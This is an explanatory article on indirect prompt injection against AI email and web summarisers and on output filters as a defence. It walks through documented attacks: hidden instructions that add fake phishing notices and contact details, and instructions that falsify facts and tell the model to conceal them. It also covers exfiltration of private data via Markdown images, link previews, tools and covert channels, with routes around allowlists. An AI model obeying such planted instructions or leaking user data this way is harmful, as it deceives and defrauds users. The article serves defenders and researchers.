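# Output filtering of LLM summaries: removing injected contact details and preventing data exfiltration

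## The summariser, the attacker and the output filter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Email programs, browsers and office suites use LLMs to summarise material that other people wrote. Anyone who can get text into an email, web page or shared document can include instructions in it, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The resulting summary can contain things the user never requested, such as the attacker's phone number or private data that the attacker wants to collect. An output filter is code, or a second model, that inspects, changes or blocks a response after the model generates it and before it takes effect.

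*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the problem. Earlier work had assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues built test assistants on OpenAI's models, gave them mock tools for reading email, sending email and looking through an address book, and planted instructions in the material the assistants read. In one demonstration, the assistant read a poisoned message, looked through the address book and sent the message on. In another, planted instructions made Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, give wrong summaries. The paper tested models available in 2023 and reported no success rates, but models still have the weakness it identified, which is that they receive instructions and data in a form that does not keep the two apart.

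### One email, step by step

Dana (dana@example.com) buys office furniture for a small firm. She asks her mail program's summariser for the sender of a supplier's email, a three-sentence summary and any deadline. The email comes from orders@supplier.example.com. In the visible text, the supplier says that forty chairs will arrive a week late and asks Dana to confirm the new date by calling 202-555-0142 by 18 June.

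The application first fetches the message from the mail server. An HTML email can contain a lot that Dana's screen never shows. Microsoft, which defends its Copilot assistants against this attack, gives white text on a white background and non-printing characters as examples. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security firm Barracuda often found HTML comments, invisible styling, encoded data and zero-width characters. These techniques keep the human reader from noticing an injection, but an injection doesn't need them and can even be in a plain text file.

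Next the application joins the pieces. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this step as F(p || d), where p is the prompt, d is the data, || joins them end to end, and F is the model. For Dana, p is the developer's standing instructions and her request, and d is the email, including its hidden parts unless something has removed them. Some summarisers also give the model other messages from the mailbox, which the application retrieves for context or the model finds by calling a search tool.

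The model reads the joined string and generates a response, either as running text or as named fields (here sender, summary and deadline) that the application can handle one at a time. When the application displays the result, it may turn addresses into links and load images.

Now suppose that an attacker has taken over the supplier's mail account and added a hidden paragraph to the message.

In case A, the paragraph makes the model add the attacker's phone number to the summary, in the line "Support contact: 202-555-0199". An inserted contact detail is any phone number, email address or link of the attacker's that appears in a summary this way.

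In case B, the added line reads "Related contacts: lee.home@example.com, mei.home@example.com". These are the private addresses of two of Dana's colleagues, which appear in older messages in her mailbox but not in the supplier's email. An extracted contact detail is a private address or number that an injection draws out of the user's data. Case B can happen only if the summariser gives the model access to more of the mailbox than the message being summarised.

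### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so the database never parses the input as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that this solution does not carry over to language models because English, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser separate code from data. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

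David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the two attacks differ because a model only ever predicts the next token. On this view, prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges on their behalf.

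Developers use tags to mark one part of the model's input as the user's words and another as the output of a tool, and they train the model to give them different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect the way the model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then placed text that sounded like a user inside the tags for tool output. In one model, the style of the text outweighed the tag, and the probe assigned the text to the user with a probability of about 88% and to the tool with about 9%.

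This matters for attacks as well as for probes. Ye and colleagues found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. They also have some evidence that the link is causal. In a related attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, they rephrased the text to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

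An experiment closer to Dana's situation supports the same conclusion. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) asked agents to summarise a web page while holding a dummy secret that their instructions told them to protect. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, leaked nothing under ten kinds of plainly worded attack. When the page presented the same leak as routine data handling, the strongest wordings succeeded every time. Rahman and Kim then deleted the confidentiality instruction. The success rate of the reworded attacks rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, a smaller change than between two runs of an identical set-up. So the attack probably worked because the model took the injected instruction as part of its task, not because it wore down a refusal.

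*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without enforced separation. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed in practice, and the rate can be low.

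### Where the harm happens

In Case A, the harm occurs when Dana reads the summary. The false line appears beside an accurate deadline, in her own program's typeface, so she has no particular reason to doubt it. If she calls, the person who answers can ask for a password or a payment. The attacker doesn't need access to her mailbox or any response from her software. Barracuda has described a similar attack, in which a hidden block in an invoice email told the summarising AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. Attackers can inject other content too. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes the Gemini email case of July 2025, in which zero-size text turned an email summary into a false security alert.

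Displaying the summary in case B does not by itself harm anyone, because Dana was already allowed to read her colleagues' addresses and the summary shows them to no one else. The harm comes from exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who is not allowed to have it. Dana might paste the summary into her reply to the supplier, or the software might send the data out through an image or link whose web address contains it. With an image, this can happen as soon as the summary appears, without a click.

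The two cases therefore need different defences. Preventing the application from contacting unknown servers can stop an automatic leak in case B, but it does not help in case A, because the reader can call a phone number without the application making any network request. A list of the firm's private addresses would help a filter recognise the line in case B. The attacker's number in case A is not on any such list, and nobody at the firm has seen it before. The number does appear in the email's hidden paragraph, so a filter that checks only whether it came from the source would let it through.

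### Where each control acts

| Stage | What happens to Dana's email | What can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The application downloads the message, hidden text included | Input-side controls: remove hidden text, scan for injections |
| Join | The application combines the email with Dana's request | Input-side controls: mark the email as untrusted, leave out the rest of the mailbox |
| Generate | The model reads the string and writes a response | Input-side controls that work while the model reads, such as monitoring its internal activity |
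| Return | The application receives text or named fields | Output filter: check, change or block the response |
| Display | Dana's screen shows the summary | Display controls: load no outside images, restrict links |

An input-side control is any measure that acts before or while the model reads untrusted text. If it works, the model never writes the extra line. An output filter checks what the model produced, since the injection may have succeeded. It has to finish before the summary is displayed, because display is already too late in case A. Display controls limit what the finished summary can do on the screen. They matter most for case B, though making phone numbers unclickable would slow Dana down a little in case A.

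Developers combine these. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs detectors on the results tools return to the model and, in some products, a separate classifier on the actions the model tries to take. An attack on those products has to get past both, which gives more protection if the two fail on different attacks.

Defences at every stage can also be probabilistic or deterministic. Microsoft defines probabilistic defences as those that make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, and deterministic defences as those that guarantee by design that a particular attack fails. A narrower definition is more useful for a single filter, which is deterministic if it applies a rule that always gives the same decision on the same data, whatever an injection has made the model do. For example, a rule that deletes every field except sender, summary and deadline is deterministic,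 while asking a second model whether the summary looks suspicious is probabilistic. Narisetty and colleagues note that this kind of guardrail model is itself open to injection.

A deterministic rule guarantees only what it tests. The field rule removes the "Support contact" line in case A, but if the hidden text makes the model write the number into the second sentence of the summary, the rule will let it through every time. Rahman and Kim measured how much the choice of test matters. A rule allowing outgoing data to reach only listed destinations stopped every attack by construction. A guard that searched the outgoing text for the secret, after undoing the encodings it knew, failed every time against a simple letter-substitution cipher it did not know.

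David C recommends relying mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model. This is hard to do for summaries because much of what Dana needs to know about a line, chiefly whether it belongs in the summary, depends on meaning, which deterministic rules handle poorly.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, so it depends on how "attempt" and "goal" are defined. In case B, one experimenter might count a success when the private addresses appear in the summary, and another only when they reach the attacker's server. A display control would change only the second count. Rahman and Kim borrowed a safeguard from research on memory poisoning. They ran each test with a clean page and a poisoned one, and counted a success only if the clean run kept the secret and the poisoned run leaked it, which excludes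 leaks that would have happened without the injection.

Attack success can look very different depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the model Claude Fable 5.1, without injection detectors, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With the detectors on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios. The per-attempt rate roughly describes the risk to Dana's firm from someone who can send it only one email, while the share of scenarios with at least one success is closer to the risk from someone who can send hundreds.

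The choice of test matters as much. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In September the figure for the same model was 4.8%, after the benchmark had grown from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios to 1,804 in 37 and the set-up had changed to let some requests fall back to an older model. The attacker's route also affects the result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat but on an average of 3.77% in tests of indirect injection. The Gray Swan benchmark concentrates on harmful actions such as sending out data or moving money. An extra line in a summary, as in case A, is not an action, so a low attack success rate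 on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model would leave the line out.

Most of these rates also depend on whether the attacker may respond to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attempts in light of the defence instead of working through a fixed list. Narisetty and colleagues cite other researchers who tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most then failed more than 90% of the time. Revising an attack can take little effort. For one of the attacks on GPT-4o, Rahman and Kim put the chance of success at 52% with one randomly chosen wording and 96% with three. Anthropic's coding test is partly adaptive, since Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new one.

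A filter can reduce the attack success rate to zero by deleting everything. If Dana's filter strips every phone number from every summary, the attack in Case A fails, but the summary also loses 202-555-0142, the supplier's real number, which Dana needs to confirm the delivery. This is a false removal, meaning that the filter deleted a detail the user legitimately needed. False removals are easy to overlook because the summary still reads well without the number, and Dana may not notice until she tries to make the call on 18 June.

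## Contact details and false notices that attackers have placed in summaries

### A false password warning in Gmail

Case A has a close counterpart in Gemini, Google's assistant, which can summarise emails in Gmail. In 2025 a researcher reported a flaw in this feature to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, and *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) made it public on 10 July. The visible part of the attacker's email was harmless, but its HTML also contained white text of size zero, which Gmail displayed as blank space. The attacker formatted this text as an administrator's order telling Gemini what to write at the end of its response. A reader who asked for a summary got one, followed by a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised and a phone number to call.

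The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had only ordinary prose to inspect. Figueroa doesn't report the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not that it was reliable. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* describes a journalist repeating the attack with a false warning that sent the reader to a link instead of a phone number.

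According to Tom's Guide, Google replied that it was deploying some defences and had no evidence of real attacks like this. Five days after the disclosure, Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links.

Google also has an output filter for links. It checks the links in Gemini's response using Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and Google gives the example of an email summary in which the words "suspicious link removed" replace an unsafe address. This could have stopped the journalist's version if Safe Browsing had already identified the site. It would not have stopped the original, which used a phone number. (Figueroa had suggested scanning summaries for both.)

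It is unclear whether, or when, Google fixed the vulnerability. Google's help pages now tell users that Gemini may warn them about malicious content, omit it or decline to respond. Writing for the company's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says the problem requires continuing work rather than a one-time fix. In a related case, an attacker could write the instruction in invisible characters. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google declined to fix this because it considered the attack social engineering, which deceives a person, rather than a software flaw. Almost any inserted contact detail could be classified as social engineering for the same reason.

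### One email, three Copilot windows

The security firm Permiso tried the same idea on Microsoft's Copilot. Its *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March 2026, compares email summaries from the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

Permiso first put a blunt instruction in an email, telling Copilot to end its response with a harmless phrase. Copilot detected the instruction and refused to summarise the email. The researchers then surrounded the instruction with more ordinary business text, and the results differed across the three interfaces they tested. The Summarize button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused, though it complied in some email programs. Teams produced a normal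 summary with the attacker's text at the end.

Finally, Permiso replaced the harmless phrase with a notice headed "Action Required", which claimed that someone had signed in from an unrecognised device and included a link to secure the account. An attacker could hide the instruction with the usual HTML styling. The recipient would then see a routine email, and Copilot's panel would show what looked like a message from Microsoft.

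Permiso reports no success rates, so "usually" and "sometimes" can't be turned into numbers. The difference between the windows is still useful to anyone building a filter. Dana would think of all three as Copilot, and if her firm filtered only one, using either of the others once could expose her to the attack.

Andi Ahmeti, who did the research, was more interested in the false notice appearing inside the assistant than in Copilot following the injected instructions. In an email quoted by Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, Ahmeti said that this made the notice much more convincing. That is plausible, because people have had far more practice at distrusting emails than at distrusting summaries. But Permiso doesn't report testing how readers respond to the notice in an email and in a summary, so nobody has measured the effect in this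 case.

Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft had reproduced the behaviour by 28 January. Over the next two days, Microsoft traced part of the problem to the way certain programs displayed content and handled links. It had begun releasing changes by 17 February and finished on 11 March. The next day it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

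STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10, records an official fix and lists it as "Not Exploited". All twenty affected products are apps for Android, iOS or Mac. The entry describes the flaw as information disclosure, which matches another part of Permiso's study, where Copilot looked up recent Teams messages and put them into the attacker's link. A false notice with only a phone number discloses no information, so the entry is good evidence that Microsoft dealt with the leak but weaker evidence that Copilot will no longer add a false notice. Permiso does not report repeating its tests after the patch.

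### A mandatory "Account" section in ChatGPT

Two months later, Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, moved from emails to web pages. The researchers opened web pages in Firefox and used a menu command to have ChatGPT summarise them. The first page was a README, the introduction to a software project, on the code-hosting site GitHub. At the end of it they had added what looked like a formatting rule, which required every summary to have two sections, one for the summary itself and one headed "Account".

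ChatGPT followed the format, writing a genuine summary of the project and then an "Account" section, which told the reader that a new device had joined their account and gave a link to the researchers' site. The interface didn't mark the link as coming from the page. The researchers got the same behaviour from an article about Kosovo on their own server, so it isn't specific to GitHub. In that test, the extra link appeared under "Additional Resources". Permiso again gives no success rate.

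This attack is easier to filter when the summary has fixed fields. The rule that deletes extra fields from Dana's summary would remove an "Account" section, but ChatGPT returns running text, where that rule couldn't distinguish an unwanted heading from any other line.

In another version, a QR code replaced the link. ChatGPT displayed the picture, and a reader who scanned it with a phone would go to an address that had never appeared on the computer's screen, so link previews and blocklists on the computer couldn't check it. A filter that searches the summary's text for links would also miss this address, because it finds the address of the picture and not the one encoded in it. Ahmeti, in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, argues that programs should treat QR codes as encoded links and display material from a summarised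 page differently from the assistant's own words.

OpenAI's response was less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso reported the problem on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that manages such reports. The next day OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the behaviour from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was marked "Not Applicable" and later "duplicate". The second status means that someone had already reported the issue, which suggests that OpenAI knew about it before Permiso's report. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published three weeks later. Its timeline lists no fix, and eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* found no sign of one either.

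### False facts without any contact details

In all of these cases the attacker added something to an otherwise sound summary, but in an experiment at the security company Forcepoint, the attack replaced the summary's contents. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the small summariser that Gibney built for the test. An Outlook add-in sent the email's headers and body to a script, which joined them into one prompt and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The developer's standing instruction was little more than to act as an email summariser and summarise the email. Gibney used invented data and deliberately left out every recommended defence.

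The test compared two emails that looked the same in Outlook, except that the injected one had some extra white space above the sign-off. The reader of that email saw 537 characters, but the model received 1,009, because the HTML contained another 472 in white, zero-size text. This hidden notice described the visible message as a superseded draft, gave a different amount and date as the authoritative record, and included an instruction to the model not to mention the notice or the draft.

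Gibney decided what to count before starting, then ran each email through the summariser ten times.

| Outcome chosen in advance | Clean email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| Summary states the false amount, EUR 46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Summary states the false date, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Summary names Diego Siciliani, as the visible email does | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
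| Summary states the true deadline, 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. No summary mixed the two versions, and none mentioned the notice or the supposed draft, so a reader who saw only the summary would have found no contradiction in it.

Gibney tested one message on one model at temperature 0, a setting that removes randomness by making the model choose the most likely token every time. The ten successful runs are therefore closer to one trial repeated ten times than to ten separate trials. They show that the attack is repeatable with this email, not that it would succeed with every email or at a higher temperature. Gibney also points out that the test combined invisible text with a persuasive instruction and can't separate their effects. The summariser had no defences, so the result can't be carried over to Gemini or Copilot.

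But even one repeatable success exposes a gap in output filtering. The errors in the injected summaries were an amount and a date, so a filter that searched for the attacker's phone number, email address or link would have found nothing to remove.

If the hidden paragraph in Dana's email made the model change the deadline from 18 June to 28 June and omit the request to call, her summary would still have its three permitted fields, each with a believable value. The field rule would therefore have nothing to delete. Comparing the summary with the email would catch the false date only if the comparison used the visible text. The missing request would be harder to handle, because a filter that examines only the summary can't detect an omission, and deletion can't restore the request.

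### Injections on real web pages

All of this happened in tests. Attackers and site owners also put injections on real web pages, but few of these injections resemble the Gemini case. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 known phrasings, then separated real instructions from articles about prompt injection, partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million addresses. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only wordings like those on its list, mostly in English.

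With pages from two other scanning services, the collection grew to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system that read them, typically by making it produce nonsense. Many others were defensive, such as instructions not to reuse personal information. Of the total, 1,521 promoted a product, person or source, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets.

One wording, repeated in 1,262 injections on a single host, told the model to send the user to a named site instead of answering, which comes close to inserting a contact detail. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes a nearly invisible passage meant to make AI systems direct their users to the site it was on. Both passages ended by telling the model to stop there, so they may well come from the same source. Sewani also found a hidden footer that told summarising models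 to credit the page's author and encourage readers to get in touch about consulting or licensing.

Anyone who followed these instructions would reach the owner of the page they had asked about, so the instructions are closer to unwanted advertising than to fraud. In a similar scan, Google found hidden instructions that site owners had written to add helpful context to summaries. Google classed these as benign but noted that the same method could send readers to someone else's site.

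*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more clearly fraudulent injections. Some promoted a phishing site posing as a well-known betting platform. Another page sold fake military glasses and contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in actual use. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but published no underlying count and judged most attempts unsophisticated.

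Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections they had collected by having 13 models summarise the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models given plain text followed the injection in 3.9% of runs. The rate was 8% for small models and 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The overall rate fell to 1.1% when models received the page's HTML, partly because the markup shows that a passage is hidden and partly because some models failed on the longer input. In six cases, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

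These rates are far below Forcepoint's ten out of ten, but the two tests measured different things. Many of the web injections were instructions to output something conspicuous, such as random numbers, and they were not written for the summariser under test. Gibney wrote a single believable instruction for a program that had no defences. An attacker who wants Dana to call a number is more likely to work the way Gibney did.

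### Injections in real email

Most known injections in email target AI security scanners rather than summarizers. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), written for the email security firm Sublime, reports that almost all the injections the firm encounters try to make these scanners pass a dangerous message as safe. In the campaign it examines, the recipient got a familiar kind of phishing email with a link to a fake document. After a long blank space, the email also contained text that imitated web browser data, apparently to distract the scanner. The attackers wanted the recipient to read the email itself, not a summary.

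Even when hidden text looks like an injection, its purpose can be difficult to determine. An analyst quoted in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* thought the hidden text in another phishing email was probably aimed at the AI tools that security teams use to sort threats, but could not rule out that it was padding or a deliberate false trail.

Microsoft (2026) searched email for a set of invisible characters that can spell out a message to a model, hidden from the reader. Early matches came mostly from harmless sources, such as security gateways and researchers testing the technique. Then, on 9 February 2026, the number of matching messages jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. In the messages Microsoft sampled, the senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise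 the words. None of the sampled messages contained instructions to an AI.

So the number of emails with hidden characters can't be used as a count of injections. Microsoft searched for only one hiding technique and would have missed the zero-size letters in the Gemini case, so its results don't rule out attacks on summaries. Barracuda's invoice email shows that an attack on the reader of a summary fits easily into ordinary invoice fraud. But the example covers only the request in the email, not a payment that anyone made because of a summary.

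None of these sources identifies a person who lost money or a password that way. Such a loss would be easy to miss because the summary may exist only on the reader's screen, and the mail server keeps the email but has no record of a phone call. If Dana called 202-555-0199 and gave away her password, investigators would find a message from a real supplier and an ordinary phone call. They would connect the two only if someone thought to read the email's HTML.

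## How private data leaves through a model's output

The private addresses in case B can reach an attacker only if the summariser has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and produces output that can reach the attacker. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. A summariser that can't open Dana's older messages can't reveal her colleagues' addresses. One that can't send data out might still write the addresses into a summary, but the attacker wouldn't receive them. Untrusted text is the hardest condition to remove from an email program, because people use the program to read what others send them. Limiting the summariser to known senders wouldn't have helped Dana, whose supplier was genuine. Other signs of trust can also mislead. Infosecurity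 Magazine reports that the phishing email Barracuda analysed in October 2026 came from a public-sector domain, had a trusted spam score and listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak by mid-2025, and notes that vendors usually fixed it by blocking the channel through which the data left. After such a fix, the model may still follow the injected instructions and collect the data, but it cannot send it to the attacker.

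### Images, links and previews

Microsoft sorts the known routes into four groups: images, clickable links, tool calls and covert channels. The table below splits tool calls further and adds two routes that depend on other programs or on the user.

| Route | What sends the data | What the user does after making the request |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the response | The browser, when it fetches the picture | Nothing |
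| Link in the response | The browser, when it opens the page | Clicks |
| Link preview | The messaging service, when it fetches the page's title and picture | Nothing |
| Search, fetch or write tool | The assistant, when it calls the tool | Nothing, unless the tool needs approval |
| Message to an outsider | The assistant's email or chat tool | Nothing, unless the tool needs approval |
| Message to the user | The mail or chat program, when it loads an image in the message | Opens the message |
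| Covert channel | The assistant, through its choice of actions | Nothing |
| Pasted or forwarded text | The user | Sends it |

The image route depends on Markdown, a notation that marks headings, links and pictures with ordinary punctuation. Most chat models write in Markdown, and the application converts it to HTML for display. A Markdown image consists of a short description and a web address. An injected instruction can direct the model to use an address that starts with the attacker's host name and ends with the private data. When the application displays the summary, the browser requests the picture from the attacker's server, and the request contains the whole address. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log.

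MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists this technique as *LLM Response Rendering* (AML.T0077). MITRE defines it as hiding the private information from the user in the displayed response, so Case B is easier to notice than a real attack might be. Dana might see a small logo, or nothing, instead of a "Related contacts" line. In a demonstration by the security firm Checkmarx, the request went out even though no picture appeared in the chat. The data may also be unreadable in the address, since an attacker can have the model encode it and put it in the host name, path or query parameters. An output filter therefore has to inspect the whole response before the application renders it, including the parts Dana won't see.

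A link can carry the same data as an image, but the browser sends nothing until the user clicks. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* compares how two vendors handle images and links. Google's Gemini does not display external images, which prevents leaks through them. It still displays links, and a newly registered domain can get past its Safe Browsing check. Checkmarx reported this on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix.

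Checkmarx also made Microsoft's Copilot Chat leak a secret key from a developer's working environment through an image. Microsoft decided this was not a vulnerability, because the attack needed several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably in every environment and triggered warnings. Microsoft says it deterministically blocked image leaks after an earlier report from the researcher Johann Rehberger, but a buyer can't assume that this covers every Copilot product.

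Link previews can leak data without a click. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the service fetches the page to show its title and a picture, and that request carries the same data a click would. Willison (2024) noted in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that Rehberger had warned of this by August 2024. Apps that post to Slack can turn previews off for their own messages, but the problem persisted in newer assistants. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, was vulnerable to this attack with its default Telegram settings, and that turning previews off stopped the leak.

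### ForcedLeak: email addresses from a sales database

ForcedLeak is the closest published parallel to case B, because the stolen data was contact details. It affected Agentforce, the AI agent platform from Salesforce, whose software firms use to keep customer records. Firms can turn on Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves what a visitor types into a form on the firm's website as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Anyone on the web could therefore write text that an agent inside the firm would later read.

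The security firm Noma found that the form's Description field was large enough to hold an injection. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* gives the field's limit as 42,000 characters. The attack began only when an employee asked Agentforce an ordinary question about the new lead. The agent read the record, answered the employee and also followed the planted instructions. Willison's *ForcedLeak* shows that the instructions mixed harmless questions with a request for the leads' email addresses, then asked for a preview image whose URL would contain those addresses.

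Salesforce had a defence against this, a Content Security Policy (CSP), which limits the hosts from which a browser may load a web page's images, scripts and other resources. The policy excluded unknown hosts but still allowed a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had lapsed. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the domain was on sale for as little as $5. Noma bought it and received the leads' data in its own server's log. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

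The browser enforced the policy correctly, but a deterministic control repeats any mistake in its list. This list became wrong because a registration expired, even though nobody had edited it.

ForcedLeak also shows why a filter can't treat every private email address in a response as a leak. Sales staff have good reason to ask Agentforce for a lead's email address, so a filter that deleted all of them would often remove legitimate ones. The addresses in this attack were suspicious because they were inside the URL of an image on another host.

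Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it that September. By then Salesforce had regained control of the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted URLs, so its agents could no longer send output to other addresses. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that before Agentforce's chat window displays a response, Salesforce replaces any web address not on the list with a fixed marker for redacted URLs. The replacement covers images, links and the addresses inside HTML and CSS, so it also stops an injected page element from loading a fake login screen.

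A filter that allows only trusted URLs is deterministic and doesn't have to detect the private data, so encoding the data doesn't help the attacker. Its protection depends on which hosts administrators add to the list. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add the hosts of outside data sources they connect, such as Google Docs. According to Willison in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Superhuman's email assistant leaked messages through the Google Docs host because an attacker's Google Form there could store whatever an image request contained.

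PromptArmor also points out that redacting web addresses doesn't stop an agent from acting through tools, and recommends asking a person to approve those actions. Salesforce had announced a similar measure in its *Security Advisories* for August 2025, making confirmation mandatory for several standard Agentforce actions, including updating a customer's contact details and resetting a password.

### Tools that send while they read

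A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, such as a web search. Some tools obviously send data out. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that can write to public code repositories, where anyone could read the data. An assistant that can send email can send the attacker a copy of Dana's messages without using an image or link.

Other tools that appear only to read data can also send it out. In September 2025 a researcher, Abi Raghuram, hid white text in a PDF and had an agent in Notion, a note-taking program, process the file. As Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the agent collected the names and revenue figures of the user's clients, joined them into a long web address and passed it to the web search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, and its request delivered the data to a server the attacker controlled. A filter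 on the finished summary would not have stopped the leak, because the data left while the agent was still working.

One remedy is to stop the model from composing web addresses. Anthropic designed the fetch tool in its Claude chat app to open only addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got round this with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Paul used the site to get Claude to look for the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The order of the visits spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had access to through its memory of past chats. Anthropic, which said it had already identified the problem, stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

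That attack is close to what Microsoft calls a covert channel, in which the assistant leaks information through what it does instead of what it writes. In Microsoft's simplest example, the attacker can observe whether the assistant called a tool, and the injection makes the call stand for one bit, a yes or a no. This is a slow way to send an email address. The lower-case letters and few punctuation marks in most addresses fit into a set of 32 symbols, so each character takes five bits. The address lee.home@example.com has 20 characters and would take 100 yes-or-no signals, whereas a website with one link per symbol would need 20 visits. But an attacker who has already narrowed the possibilities to eight addresses needs only three signals to learn which is real.

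Most attackers would find it much easier to leak data through an image than through a covert channel. Covert channels matter mainly to a defender who wants a guarantee that no data leaks, because inspecting the summary's text can't rule them out while the assistant has tools whose use an outsider can observe.

### Copilot Cowork and the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out tasks across Microsoft's office programs. Microsoft says Cowork connects to Outlook, the calendar and Teams, and can send emails, post messages, browse the web and manage files. According to Microsoft's user guide, it asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams.

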